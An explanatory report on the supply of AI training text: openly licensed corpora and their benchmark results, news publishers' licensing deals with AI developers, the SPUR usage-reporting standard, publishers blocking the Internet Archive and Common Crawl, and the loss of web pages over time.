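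A stricter approach is to use only text whose owners have given permission in advance. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. They searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons licence, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a licence on a page may cover only one photograph. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence years ago may not have had AI training in mind.

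"The Common Pile" compares its corpus of openly licensed text with others by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on MMLU and ARC, which test academic knowledge, but was clearly worse at everyday reasoning on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Openly licensed text includes a lot of scholarship and government records, but the corpus has few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports, the kind of writing that seems to help most with HellaSwag.

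That experiment is a fairer comparison than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of consent because FineWeb and the Common Pile differ in almost everything, including the amount of code. Its results therefore don't measure the compliance gap for opt-outs.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and was especially good at code. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Comma could not simply be trained for that long on the same material, because reaching 2 trillion tokens already meant repeating some sources up to 16 times, and a model learns less each time text is repeated.

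Later projects have extended this work, but the shortage remains. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on the Common Pile. It is the best open model of its size in that comparison, though it trails Comma and the models trained on unlicensed text. Its main purpose is to limit copying by a stronger model. At each step, the software shifts the stronger model's next-token probabilities until they are within a fixed distance of TinyComma's, which makes it harder for the combined system to reproduce a protected passage. This reduces copying but gives owners no say over training, because the stronger model has still trained on the unlicensed text.

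*MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that models trained on its corpus outperform those trained on other permissively licensed corpora, by a margin that grows with model size. Its 211 billion tokens include synthetic text and some material that is not expressly licensed but that its makers consider low-risk. Kandpal and colleagues had excluded synthetic text because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

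Openly licensed text is scarcer in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a hundredth of what Apertus trained on. For Dutch, *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) uses only the permissively licensed portions of Common Crawl. It also excludes text under "share-alike" licences, which the Common Pile includes, because those licences might require a developer to release the whole model on the same terms. A developer following rules this strict gives up far more text than the 8 percent that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu.

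### How far the small gap can be trusted

The main weakness of the compliance-gap study is how little its models could learn. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more and faster, and that theirs were too small to test reasoning in maths and science. If the from-scratch runs drew on the same 4.5-trillion-token pool as the cooldown runs, a model trained on 100 billion tokens read only about one page in fifty, so it would have missed most Times articles even when they were in its corpus.

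The small models also never ran short of text, because removing 8 percent of a corpus still leaves far more than the 2 percent the developer used. A company that trains on nearly all the good text it can find would have to repeat pages or accept worse ones, and the experiment doesn't measure how this would affect its models.

The full corpus, FineWeb-Edu, already lacked whatever the Times had published since it disallowed CCBot. Fan and colleagues therefore compared a corpus with old Times articles to one without them, and both models lacked the recent ones. Their result is weak evidence about a developer who ignores robots.txt altogether, or about events that only recent articles describe.

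Most of the benchmarks are also too old and too general to show such losses. Many of Pinocchio's questions come from Wikipedia, which stayed available. The losses may be larger for rarer facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a benchmark of obscure questions and dropped those whose source sites had opted out of AI use through Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls. This removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4 percent. So opted-out sites matter more for obscure facts than their 8 percent share of FineWeb-Edu suggests.

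The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 54.4 to 55.0 when those questions were dropped, so it evidently did only slightly worse on them than on the rest. That could mean the answers were available elsewhere, or that Google had collected the pages before the sites opted out. Dropping the questions respects the publishers, but it makes the benchmark useless for measuring the compliance gap, since those are the questions a compliant model would be most likely to fail.

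Many news sites still admit AI crawlers, so the best evidence about heavier blocking is the third model in the from-scratch experiment, which was trained without any of the news publishers on a list. That still left nearly nine tenths of the corpus. If developers also had to obey terms of service, they could lose about 45 percent of C4, and fewer permitted copies would remain to replace the lost text. Nobody has tested a model under those conditions.

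### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would require training matched models with at least 8 billion parameters on four corpora. The first would be the full corpus, including recent articles from sites that now block crawlers. The second would leave out opted-out sites. The third would also leave out copies of their pages on other sites, and the fourth would leave out enough further sites to halve the corpus. Researchers would need to train each model a second time on the same corpus to tell a real gap from chance.

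Researchers would have to draw the questions from the excluded pages, include some about events after the sites began blocking, and sort them by how many permitted pages contain the answer. If the full-corpus model did better only on facts that no permitted page contains, developers would know what they lose by obeying opt-outs and which publishers to pay for it. If it also did better on reasoning or medicine in general, the large companies' case for training on a broad range of pages would be much stronger.

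A public project could afford the training. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so eight runs of an 8B model on 2 trillion tokens each would take about 12 percent of the compute used for the first Apertus 70B. The text is harder to get because Common Crawl doesn't have the recent articles. A publisher or a developer with a licence would have to supply them.

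## What licensing deals open up, and for whom

A developer can try to license recent articles from a newspaper that blocks its crawlers. Licensing deals cover quite different things, and only some deals change what a model learns.

An archive licence gives a developer old articles, often for training. The developer adds them to its corpus, and what the model learns from them remains after the contract ends. A live licence lets a chatbot fetch or receive new articles while it answers a question. The chatbot bases its answer on the text, a practice the industry calls grounding, but the model doesn't change. A display licence lets the developer show passages to users, usually with a credit and a link. Many deals combine these rights, and the public statements are often too vague to show which ones the developer bought.

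### Six deals and their terms

The Associated Press (AP), which earns most of its revenue from licensing, was an early seller. It licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in return for the use of OpenAI's technology and expertise, according to AP's own report, which Fortune carried as *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). Neither company disclosed a price.

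News Corp signed a broader deal with OpenAI in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the deal gives OpenAI access to current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, The Australian and other titles, which it may display in answers and use "to enhance its products". That phrase could easily include training, but the announcement never uses the word "training". The deal excludes News Corp's other businesses, such as the book publisher HarperCollins. The Journal reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

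Meta's agreement with the conservative news company Newsmax allows Meta to use archived and current articles both to train its search and discovery tools and to help answer users' searches, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026).

Forums and academic publishers sell text too. Before its 2024 public offering, Reddit disclosed that data licences it signed that January were worth $203 million in total and ran for two to three years. Google said it would display Reddit's posts and train on them. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million initially and further sums each year until 2027 for non-exclusive access to its academic content.

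The newest and narrowest deal is the one Anthropic reportedly signed with AP just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Two unnamed people told Adweek about it (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*), but neither company has confirmed it publicly. It would be Anthropic's first licence with a news publisher. In August, media executives had said that Anthropic planned no such licences because it considered its use of their content fair use.

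Accounts of what Anthropic bought differ. Ehsan describes polling data and says Adweek did not mention election results or the AP archive. 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes live election results. In either case, Claude received a live feed for its answers on election night, and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic is allowed to train on AP's articles.

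| Seller and buyer | What the deal covers | Price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, 2023 | Part of AP's text archive | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Current and archived news, for display and to "enhance" products | Reportedly over $250 million in total | Multi-year, reportedly five |
| Reddit and several buyers, 2024 | Users' posts, for display and training in Google's case | $203 million in total | Two to three years |
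| Informa and Microsoft, 2024 | Academic content | Over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | Payments to 2027 |
| Newsmax and Meta, 2026 | Archived and current news, for training and search | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AP and Anthropic, 2026 | Election-night data for answers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Sellers seem to avoid exclusive contracts. AP has also supplied Google with a live feed and joined Microsoft's content marketplace. News Corp later licensed its articles to Meta in a three-year deal worth up to $50 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). A competitor that can afford the same text can therefore often license it.

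Licensing prices vary widely. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI's deals with two Indian newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Those sums are small for OpenAI but far above the six-figure licences a library was negotiating for newspaper data a few years ago.

### Deals that show in robots.txt

Some publishers let in only the crawlers of a company that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 while disallowing others. They attribute this to licensing agreements. A newspaper with such a deal might write:

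```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Some of the reputable news sites counted as blocking "at least one AI crawler" are therefore open to developers that paid for a license.

An outsider can't tell from robots.txt whether a publisher has a licensing deal with OpenAI or what the deal covers. Many sites without a deal allow GPTBot because they want to appear in ChatGPT. A deal may also not show up in robots.txt if the publisher sends its articles through a direct feed. And robots.txt doesn't show what OpenAI may do with the pages it crawls, so a newspaper that sold only display rights could have the same file as one that sold training rights.

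The six newspapers' rules may also have changed since 2025. The Journal has switched to a whitelist, and Le Monde now has deals with Perplexity and Meta as well as OpenAI.

### Paying by the page

A site owner too small to negotiate with OpenAI could charge crawlers automatically through Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server can reply with a price instead. The crawler then either repeats the request with an agreement to pay or doesn't get the page. A crawler that passes as a human visitor can avoid the charge.

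MediaPost reports that IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's standards body, has proposed a framework that supports charging per crawl, among other methods. A separate standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL), supported by publishers including People Inc. and USA Today Co., lets a site state its terms in a form that software can read, though stating a price doesn't oblige anyone to pay it.

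Digiday reports that when USA Today Co. joined Microsoft's marketplace in October 2025, before it had opened, Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was to be the first customer. AP joined days later. Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing* describes the marketplace as pay-per-use, so a publisher's income depends on how often AI products use its work. By contrast, People Inc. calls its Meta deal "all-you-can-eat".

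Announcements of these schemes are easier to find than evidence of payments made through them. In July 2026, Cosmin Ene, who promotes payment by use, expected it to bring publishers no meaningful revenue for another 12 to 24 months, according to the media journalist Ulrike Langer.

One obstacle to licensing deals is that developers have easier ways to get the text. Alex Springer, who leads technical work for a publishers' coalition, points out that services such as Exa and Parallel offer free credits for fetching web content (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). Getting an article that way takes far less time than negotiating for permission.

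### SPUR and its reporting standard

Springer's coalition, Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), wants publishers to know how AI products use their articles. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph founded it early in 2026. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had more than 80 members by October, including The New York Times. SPUR doesn't sell licences for its members, who still make their own deals.

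A publisher currently has little information about how an AI company uses its articles after crawling them. The company can fetch an article once, keep a copy and use it in a thousand answers, while the publisher's logs show a single visit. The publisher then has to price a licence without knowing how often the buyer uses its work.

SPUR's standard, whose first full version appeared on 2 October 2026, asks AI companies to report five events:

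1. The system retrieves an article, from the site or from a stored copy.
2. It uses the article as material for an answer.
3. It cites the article.
4. It shows the user some of the article.
5. The user engages with it, for example by clicking a link.

Training isn't one of the five. A developer could follow the standard, train a model on a newspaper's whole archive and have nothing to report until the system used an article to answer someone. This is a large gap, because SPUR's mission statement lists training among the uses that concern it. A licence could, however, require separate reports on training.

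The standard also relies heavily on AI companies to report honestly. Langer points out that a publisher's server can independently confirm only the first event, a crawler fetching a page. The AI company alone reports the other four, and would often owe money for them. David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, suggests that publishers write audit rights into their contracts and let intermediaries check the numbers. He compares this with online advertising, where fraud fell after independent verification became routine.

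Adoption so far is mostly on the sellers' side. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* reports that three licensing and infrastructure firms, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, plan to build the standard into their products. By early October, no AI company had committed to it. SPUR had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed. Later that month, seven publisher groups backed the standard in an appeal to the EU and Canada (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*).

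Some publishers doubt they need a coalition. Le Monde has deals that guarantee it minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked why he should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". Buttle replied that the AI companies were really paying Le Monde to reduce their legal risk, and that they would use its content with or without a deal.

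If Buttle is right, a licence may bring in money without giving the publisher much control, which is awkward for publishers who block crawlers to get one. Dreyfus's practical point still holds, because Le Monde already has the money and SPUR can't yet offer a comparable sum. Publishers can also combine the two approaches, as the Guardian and the Financial Times do by belonging to SPUR and having deals with OpenAI.

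### Does payment restore what blocking removes?

A licence can give the developer that pays for it access to the blocked pages, and also to paywalled articles or decades of printed newspapers that were never on the web.

Licensing deals don't restore articles to public corpora. If the Journal admits GPTBot but disallows CCBot, OpenAI gets its articles but Common Crawl doesn't, so FineWeb and other corpora made from later crawls won't contain them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in FineWeb's first release from 2020 and 0.26 percent in the 2025 release they compared it with. They don't show that blocking caused the fall, but if it did, a license from every one of those outlets to OpenAI would not raise their share of FineWeb.

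The amount of missing text is small enough to buy. Each release had at least 170 billion tokens, and a fall of 0.2 percentage points in a release of that size is roughly 340 million tokens. A newspaper archive of a million articles, at 800 tokens each, would contain 800 million. A single deal could therefore supply more than twice the lost volume, but the text would reflect one newspaper's view of the world instead of hundreds, and a token count would not show that loss of variety.

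Licensing money also doesn't go to the same sites that block crawlers. Many small newspapers have no deal, including the community papers now suing OpenAI. Reliability is only one of the reasons developers choose what to buy. Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could help Meta's shopping features. A developer with that aim might pay for restaurant and gadget reviews before coverage of a town council.

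Licences for live data make up for lost access to current information rather than lost training text. Anthropic's reported deal let Claude answer questions on election night, when older training text could not have helped. But if Anthropic didn't train on the data, the deal would add nothing to what a later Claude model knows about the election without the feed.

Publishers could still argue that blocking works because it makes developers pay. 凤凰网 reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, and that Claude struggled with questions about recent events as a result. The AP deal fits that account but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic might have bought the election data anyway, and one narrow deal doesn't show that the company will pay for ordinary articles.

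### Can universities and small firms buy the same text?

The known prices favour rich developers. Even the cheapest newspaper deal here, at an estimated $3 million a year, would be a heavy cost for a university project, and it covers only one newspaper group. The buyers in the six deals include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and no known buyer is a university or nonprofit.

Paying by the page would help a small firm that needs a few thousand articles, but it would help much less with training. A Common Crawl release covers two to three billion addresses. If every page cost a hypothetical tenth of a cent, one crawl would cost $2 million to $3 million, and at one cent it would cost $20 million to $30 million. Many sites would charge nothing, but Common Crawl gives its data away, so it would have no sales to cover whatever it did pay. It would also need each owner's permission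 to pass the pages on, which a payment for crawling may well not include.

The rich developers' advantage has limits. Most of the old crawls are still free, and their makers can't restrict copies that universities have already downloaded. Non-exclusive deals let publishers offer cheaper academic licences. When Reddit announced its agreement with Google in 2024, it said its data interface would remain free for noncommercial use below a certain volume. That may be enough to study a few communities, but not to assemble a corpus on Google's scale.

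The small compliance gap also suggests that a small model loses little general knowledge without licensed text. But no published experiment has compared a model trained on licensed news with an otherwise identical model trained without it, so the full size of the disadvantage is unknown.

### What auditors can no longer see

None of the public statements about the six deals gives outside researchers or auditors a right to inspect the licensed text. Buttle's proposed audit rights wouldn't do so either. They would let a publisher check how often an AI company used its articles, but wouldn't let a scientist check what a model had learned. SPUR's reports have the same limit, because under an early version of its rules, the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, each publisher receives only the events that concern its own content.

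The contracts are also hard to see. PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026) describes a licence under which Fox supplies Meta with multimedia content for training. Meta mistakenly sent unredacted copies to authors and publishers who are suing it. In October 2026 Fox asked the court to make them destroy the copies, arguing that the price is commercially sensitive. The plaintiffs want to use the price to show what Meta saved by not paying for their works, and they offered to limit access to their lawyers.

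This secrecy affects anyone who uses public corpora to investigate a model. Suppose a model accurately describes a 1987 bribery case in a small town, and a researcher wants to find the source in its training data. The researcher searches FineWeb, Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine and finds nothing. The story may have come from a newspaper's digitised archive, which the developer licensed and which never appeared on the open web.

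Failing to find a text in public crawls was never conclusive evidence that a model hadn't been trained on it, since large developers also run their own crawls. But the pages they collected were usually public at some point, so another crawler or a web archive might have saved them. Outsiders have no such alternative source for a newspaper's private archive. This also weakens tests of whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

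A researcher may still be able to read the 1987 article in a library, but that would show only that the story existed, not that the developer trained on it. To show that, the developer would have to disclose which archives it licensed for training, which years they cover and when it added them to the corpus. It could publish this list without publishing any of the articles. For a closer check, a contract could let an independent auditor search the licensed text on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

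## Whether AI developers take training data from web archives, and what blocking the archives costs

A developer that doesn't want to pay for a newspaper's old articles may be able to find many of them in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Publishers who block the Archive are trying to prevent this. Some archived pages have ended up in training data, but the documented ones came through Common Crawl in 2019, years before publishers began to block AI crawlers. The evidence that AI companies copy pages directly from the Wayback Machine is weaker. Blocking also does more harm over time, because many web pages disappear within ten years.

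### From 241 news sites to 382

In January 2026, Deck and Tameez searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites, using a database of those files kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. They looked for four crawler names that Dark Visitors, a service that tracks AI companies' user agents, had linked to the Internet Archive. They found that 241 sites, about a fifth, disallowed at least one of the four.

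USA Today Co. owned most of those 241 sites. Its share was 87 percent according to the January article, which Techdirt quotes, and about 80 percent according to the May article. The higher figure fits the other numbers better. The company owned 18 percent of the sites in the database, or about 210, and all of them disallowed the same two names. Since 210 is 87 percent of 241, about 31 of the other 957 news sites, or roughly 3 percent, had barred the Archive by January.

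By May, Deck and Tameez had found 382 sites in ten countries, 93 percent of them in the United States. Local news outlets account for 342 of the sites. Many belong to five of the seven largest U.S. local publishers: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, and Alden's two subsidiaries, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

*Wayback Machine 429*, a German technology blog post (Sakis, 2026), describes this as growth of about half between January and May. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Deck and Tameez searched more widely the second time. They checked robots.txt files outside Welsh's database, and they added the name Heritrix and two variations after confirming that the Archive used them. A newspaper that had disallowed Heritrix for years could have entered the count for the first time in May. The number of sites blocking the Archive probably did rise, but the two totals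 don't show by how much. Sakis was still using the May count in September.

Heritrix is crawling software that libraries other than the Internet Archive can also run, and Archive-It, the Archive's service for institutions, uses it for its standard crawls. A publisher that disallows Heritrix or Archive-It to keep articles out of the Wayback Machine may also block a university library that is building a collection on local elections.

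Some publishers disallow names that the Wayback Machine doesn't use. This hardly affects the figure for USA Today Co., whose papers also disallow the genuine archive.org_bot, but it matters a great deal for another widely quoted count. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block "ia_archiverbot", based on an analysis by Originality AI, which makes AI-text detection software. Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use that name, so the 23 publishers tried to keep the Archive out, but some may not have succeeded. Fortune (2026) then described the 23 as part of the 241. But ia_archiverbot was not one of the four names behind the January count, so a site can be in one group and not the other.

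Some rules blocking the Archive are also older than the dispute over AI. The Intercept (2023) reports that The New York Times disallowed "ia_archiver" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That crawler had captured huge numbers of pages for the Archive in earlier years.

### What each kind of block does to the record

A count of robots.txt files covers only one way site owners restrict the Archive. Some restrictions stop the Archive from saving a page, and others only stop readers from seeing the saved copy.

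| Measure | Example | Pages published afterwards | Copies already saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in robots.txt | USA Today Co.'s papers | Asks the crawler not to save them | Stay visible, unless the Archive applies the rule to old copies |
| Refusal at the server | The New York Times | Stops the Archive's crawler | Stay visible |
| Removal from the API and URL search | The Guardian | The crawler can still save them | Articles are harder to find |
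| Exclusion from the Wayback Machine | Des Moines Register | Readers can't see them | Readers can't see them |
| Access to the homepage only | Reddit | Stops the crawler from saving posts, comments and profiles | Stay visible |

The Times told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, and at the end of 2025 it also added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt.

The Guardian's arrangement probably does the least permanent damage. WIRED reports that the paper doesn't block the crawler, so the Archive can keep saving articles that most readers can't easily reach. The Archive could make those copies public if the Guardian later changes its mind or closes, but it would have no copy of a Times article that its crawler never fetched. A count based on robots.txt would include the Times but miss the Guardian.

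Excluding a site from the Wayback Machine affects access to pages already archived as well as future ones. Entering the Des Moines Register's address brings up a message that the site "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine", according to Techdirt. It is unclear from the message whether the Archive has deleted the files or only hidden them. Readers can't see the pages today in either case, but future historians could still use hidden files if the Archive restored access.

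Reddit announced its restrictions on the Internet Archive in August 2025. Ars Technica's *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping* reports that the Wayback Machine can no longer document deleted posts, a particular user's activity or Reddit's many small communities. It can still keep a daily record of the most popular posts and headlines.

Some blocks affect archives without targeting them. According to Pixel Envy, the Financial Times blocks any bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and the Internet Archive. Even if the paper were persuaded that the Wayback Machine was harmless, it would still have to make an exception to its paywall to let the archive in.

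### How archived pages got into C4

The best evidence that archived pages become training data comes from the training dataset C4. The Washington Post analysed C4 in 2023 and found that the Wayback Machine's domain, web.archive.org, ranked 187th among about 15 million domains.

Google's researchers built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, so CCBot must have followed links to archived pages and saved them like any other pages. The presence of Wayback Machine pages in C4 therefore doesn't mean that anyone at Google scraped the archive.

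Crawlers that obey robots.txt can still collect a publisher's articles from a web archive, even if the publisher blocks them. Suppose a newspaper disallows CCBot, and a blog links to the Wayback Machine's copy of one of its articles. When CCBot follows the link, it checks the rules at web.archive.org, not the newspaper's, because a robots.txt file applies only to the host that serves it. In a comment quoted by Nieman Lab, Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, said that neither AI scrapers nor the Internet Archive "matches the robots.txt rules at the ..." with its policies on archived copies.

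A program that checks only the host of an archived newspaper article would treat the article as belonging to the Internet Archive and keep it, even if the newspaper has opted out. A developer that wanted to honour opt-outs could fix this fairly easily, because the address of a page in the Wayback Machine contains the original address, which a program can use to check the newspaper's rules.

The Archive could also ask AI crawlers to stay away. In January 2026, the robots.txt file at archive.org didn't disallow any of them and included the line "Please crawl our files", according to a Nieman Lab passage that a reader quoted on Techdirt. That file doesn't apply to the Wayback Machine, which is on a separate host, web.archive.org. Publishers can still reasonably find the invitation hard to reconcile with Graham's assurance that the Wayback Machine is for human readers.

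C4 is weak evidence of what developers do now, because in April 2019 publishers had no AI crawlers to block and CCBot could fetch most newspapers' articles from their own sites. A ranking by domain also doesn't show how many of the archived pages were news, or how many came from sites that had already closed. The ranking proves that archived pages can end up in training data, but not that a developer has used an archive to get articles that a publisher had tried to withhold.

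### Whether AI companies scrape the Wayback Machine directly

News publishers have no confirmed case of AI developers taking training data from web archives, but Reddit spokesperson Tim Rathschmidt told The Verge that the company had been "made aware of instances" in which AI companies broke platforms' rules and scraped data from the Wayback Machine (quoted in beSpacific's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*).

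Reddit would not tell Ars Technica which companies it meant, and it published no logs. It also has a commercial reason to close free sources, since it sells the same posts to Google and OpenAI. But Reddit says it based its concern on actual cases, and the usual summary that site owners have only hypothetical fears omits this. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks* (2026) names Reddit among the organisations that acted on "unfounded concerns". That description is too strong unless the Archive has checked Reddit's cases and found nothing.

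The best-documented case of bulk downloading involved the text of the Archive's digitised, public-domain works rather than its saved web pages. On a holiday weekend in May 2023, a flood of requests from 64 machines rented from Amazon took the Archive offline. According to The Desk (2023), the Archive first blamed an "AI company harvesting Internet Archive texts at an extreme rate", then said the culprit might have been "just an eager user".

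Graham later told Nieman Lab that an AI company was responsible. The Archive had blocked the machines twice before it contacted the company, which apologised, stopped and made a donation. Bulk extraction is therefore a realistic danger, since at least one AI company has apparently taken material from the Archive heavily enough to bring the site down. However, that material was old books that are free to copy, not newspaper articles.

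More recent traffic did hit the Wayback Machine. On 15 September 2026 Graham published an apology to readers who had been getting the error "429 Too Many Requests", sometimes after requesting a single page. According to Sakis, Graham explained that high-volume waves of automated requests were hitting the service, and that the defences that kept it running sometimes blocked people too. Graham did not identify who sent the requests.

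Participants in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, suspected that commercial scraping services fetch the Wayback Machine's copy of a page when their bots can't get it from the original site. If that is happening, it is the back door that publishers describe, and the AI company that receives the page may not know where it came from. Sakis notes that nobody has proved it.

The traffic could also be unrelated to publishers' blocks. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) describes academic library sites that slow down or crash under data-scraping bots. Libraries attract scrapers because they hold a great deal of text, as does the Wayback Machine. In *Impact of bots on Wayback?*, an Archive-It customer who asked other users about missing captures noted that the service's status page also listed disruptions due to bots. A rise in traffic alone can't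 show whether the bots want blocked news, dead websites or everything.

Some press reports claim more than this evidence supports. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* states as fact that AI companies train on archived news without permission or payment. That is true of the archived text in Common Crawl, and probably of much else. But there is little evidence beyond Reddit's unpublished cases that companies scrape the Wayback Machine to get around publishers' blocks.

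The Archive could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures from its logs, without identifying readers, on how much suspected bot traffic goes to its copies of sites that block AI crawlers, compared with similar sites that don't. If bots used the Wayback Machine as a fallback, requests for a newspaper's archived pages should jump soon after the newspaper blocks AI crawlers. A newspaper could also run a test by putting a meaningless invented phrase on a page that it serves only to the Archive's crawler. If a chatbot later repeated the phrase, the text would almost certainly have passed through the Archive. If no chatbot repeated it, that would be weaker evidence that the page hadn't been used, since a model may not memorize every page it was trained on.

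Until someone does this, publishers have to decide whether to block the archives without knowing how large the risk is. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, said of the blocks: "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." He may well be right that blocking is rational for a single publisher, which gets some protection from a possible loss of licensing income while other people bear most of the damage to the historical record.

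### Common Crawl's dispute with publishers

Common Crawl is a separate case, because AI developers openly train on its crawls. Publishers evidently object, since 240 of the 241 news sites in the January count also disallowed Common Crawl.

In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl was supplying AI developers with paywalled articles and had misled publishers who asked it to remove their work.

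The charge that Common Crawl collects paywalled articles depends on how some news sites deliver them. These sites send the full article to every visitor, along with a script that hides the text from non-subscribers. A reader's browser runs the script, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't, so it collects the complete article. Common Crawl replied that it collects only publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in to websites and doesn't go behind paywalls.

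Both accounts can be true of the same page. The newspaper's server sent CCBot the text, so CCBot didn't break into anything. But developers can still download, free of charge, an article that readers have to pay for. A publisher can prevent this by checking for a subscription before the server sends the article, but it then has to arrange separate access for any search engine it wants to read the full text.

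More seriously, Reisner found that Common Crawl had told publishers it was carrying out their removal requests while their articles were still in its data. The file dates suggested that it had not changed any stored pages since 2016. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the file format was meant to be "immutable". Reisner also found that a search tool on Common Crawl's site showed no captures for some publishers whose pages were still in the data.

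Common Crawl denied having lied to publishers. Its denial doesn't explain the file dates, and anyone who downloads the crawls can check whether the articles are there. If Reisner is right about the search tool, a publisher that used it to check whether its articles had been removed would have gotten the wrong answer.

Leaving old crawls unaltered is reasonable because two researchers who download the same release five years apart can be sure they are studying the same pages. But an organisation that does this should tell publishers that it can't delete individual pages, or that it can only stop distributing whole files. It might instead publish a list of withdrawn addresses and ask users to remove those pages from their copies, which would leave compliance to the users.

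None of this shows that AI developers take training data from the Wayback Machine. Blocking Common Crawl cuts off a known source of training text, while blocking the Internet Archive may cut off little or none and harms everyone who uses the Wayback Machine to read old pages.

### How much of the web disappears

The US-based Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Across all the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023, about a quarter were gone. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl's archived crawls because sampling the live web would have missed pages that had already disappeared.

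The Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15 percent of those vanished pages, according to an analysis by Internet Archive data scientist Sawood Alam. Taken literally, this means about 25 of every 100 pages in Pew's sample had disappeared, and the Wayback Machine held fewer than 4 of those 25. Most vanished pages would therefore be missing from the Archive even without any blocking.

The Archive loses many pages even without blocking, but a newspaper that blocks it probably deprives it of more than the average suggests. The average vanished page was probably obscure, while newspapers are well linked and in steady demand, so the Archive is more likely to have saved a newspaper's front page than a plumber's price list.

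If each of a chain's 200 local papers publishes 20 articles a day, the chain produces about 1.5 million articles a year. At Pew's rate for 2013, more than half a million of them would be offline ten years later. Pew's figure covers web pages in general, so the rate for newspapers could be higher or lower. Some articles would survive in commercial databases or in print, but for many local stories there may be no other copy that the public can read.

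Newspapers also close. Masnick mentions the Rocky Mountain News, which shut down in 2009 after 150 years, and more than 2,100 other newspapers that have closed since 2004. Even if a newspaper that blocks the Archive today intends to keep its own website running forever, its next owner or a bankruptcy court may shut the site down.

The loss is hard to see while the original pages are still online. Edward McCain, a journalism librarian at the University of Missouri, told Deck and Tameez that "we may have some workarounds" for now, but that blocking weakens a vital source over the long run. By the Archive's count, more than 100 news articles a month already cite or rely on material in the Wayback Machine, often to verify a claim or recover deleted material.

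Some gaps have causes other than a publisher's decision. In a message that appears in beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages*, Graham told a librarian who had noticed missing pages that the main cause was the Archive's backlog. It had saved pages faster than it could index them, so readers couldn't find copies it already had. A researcher who can't find an article from 2025 can't tell from that alone whether the publisher blocked the crawler, the crawler never visited the page, or the copy hasn't been indexed yet.

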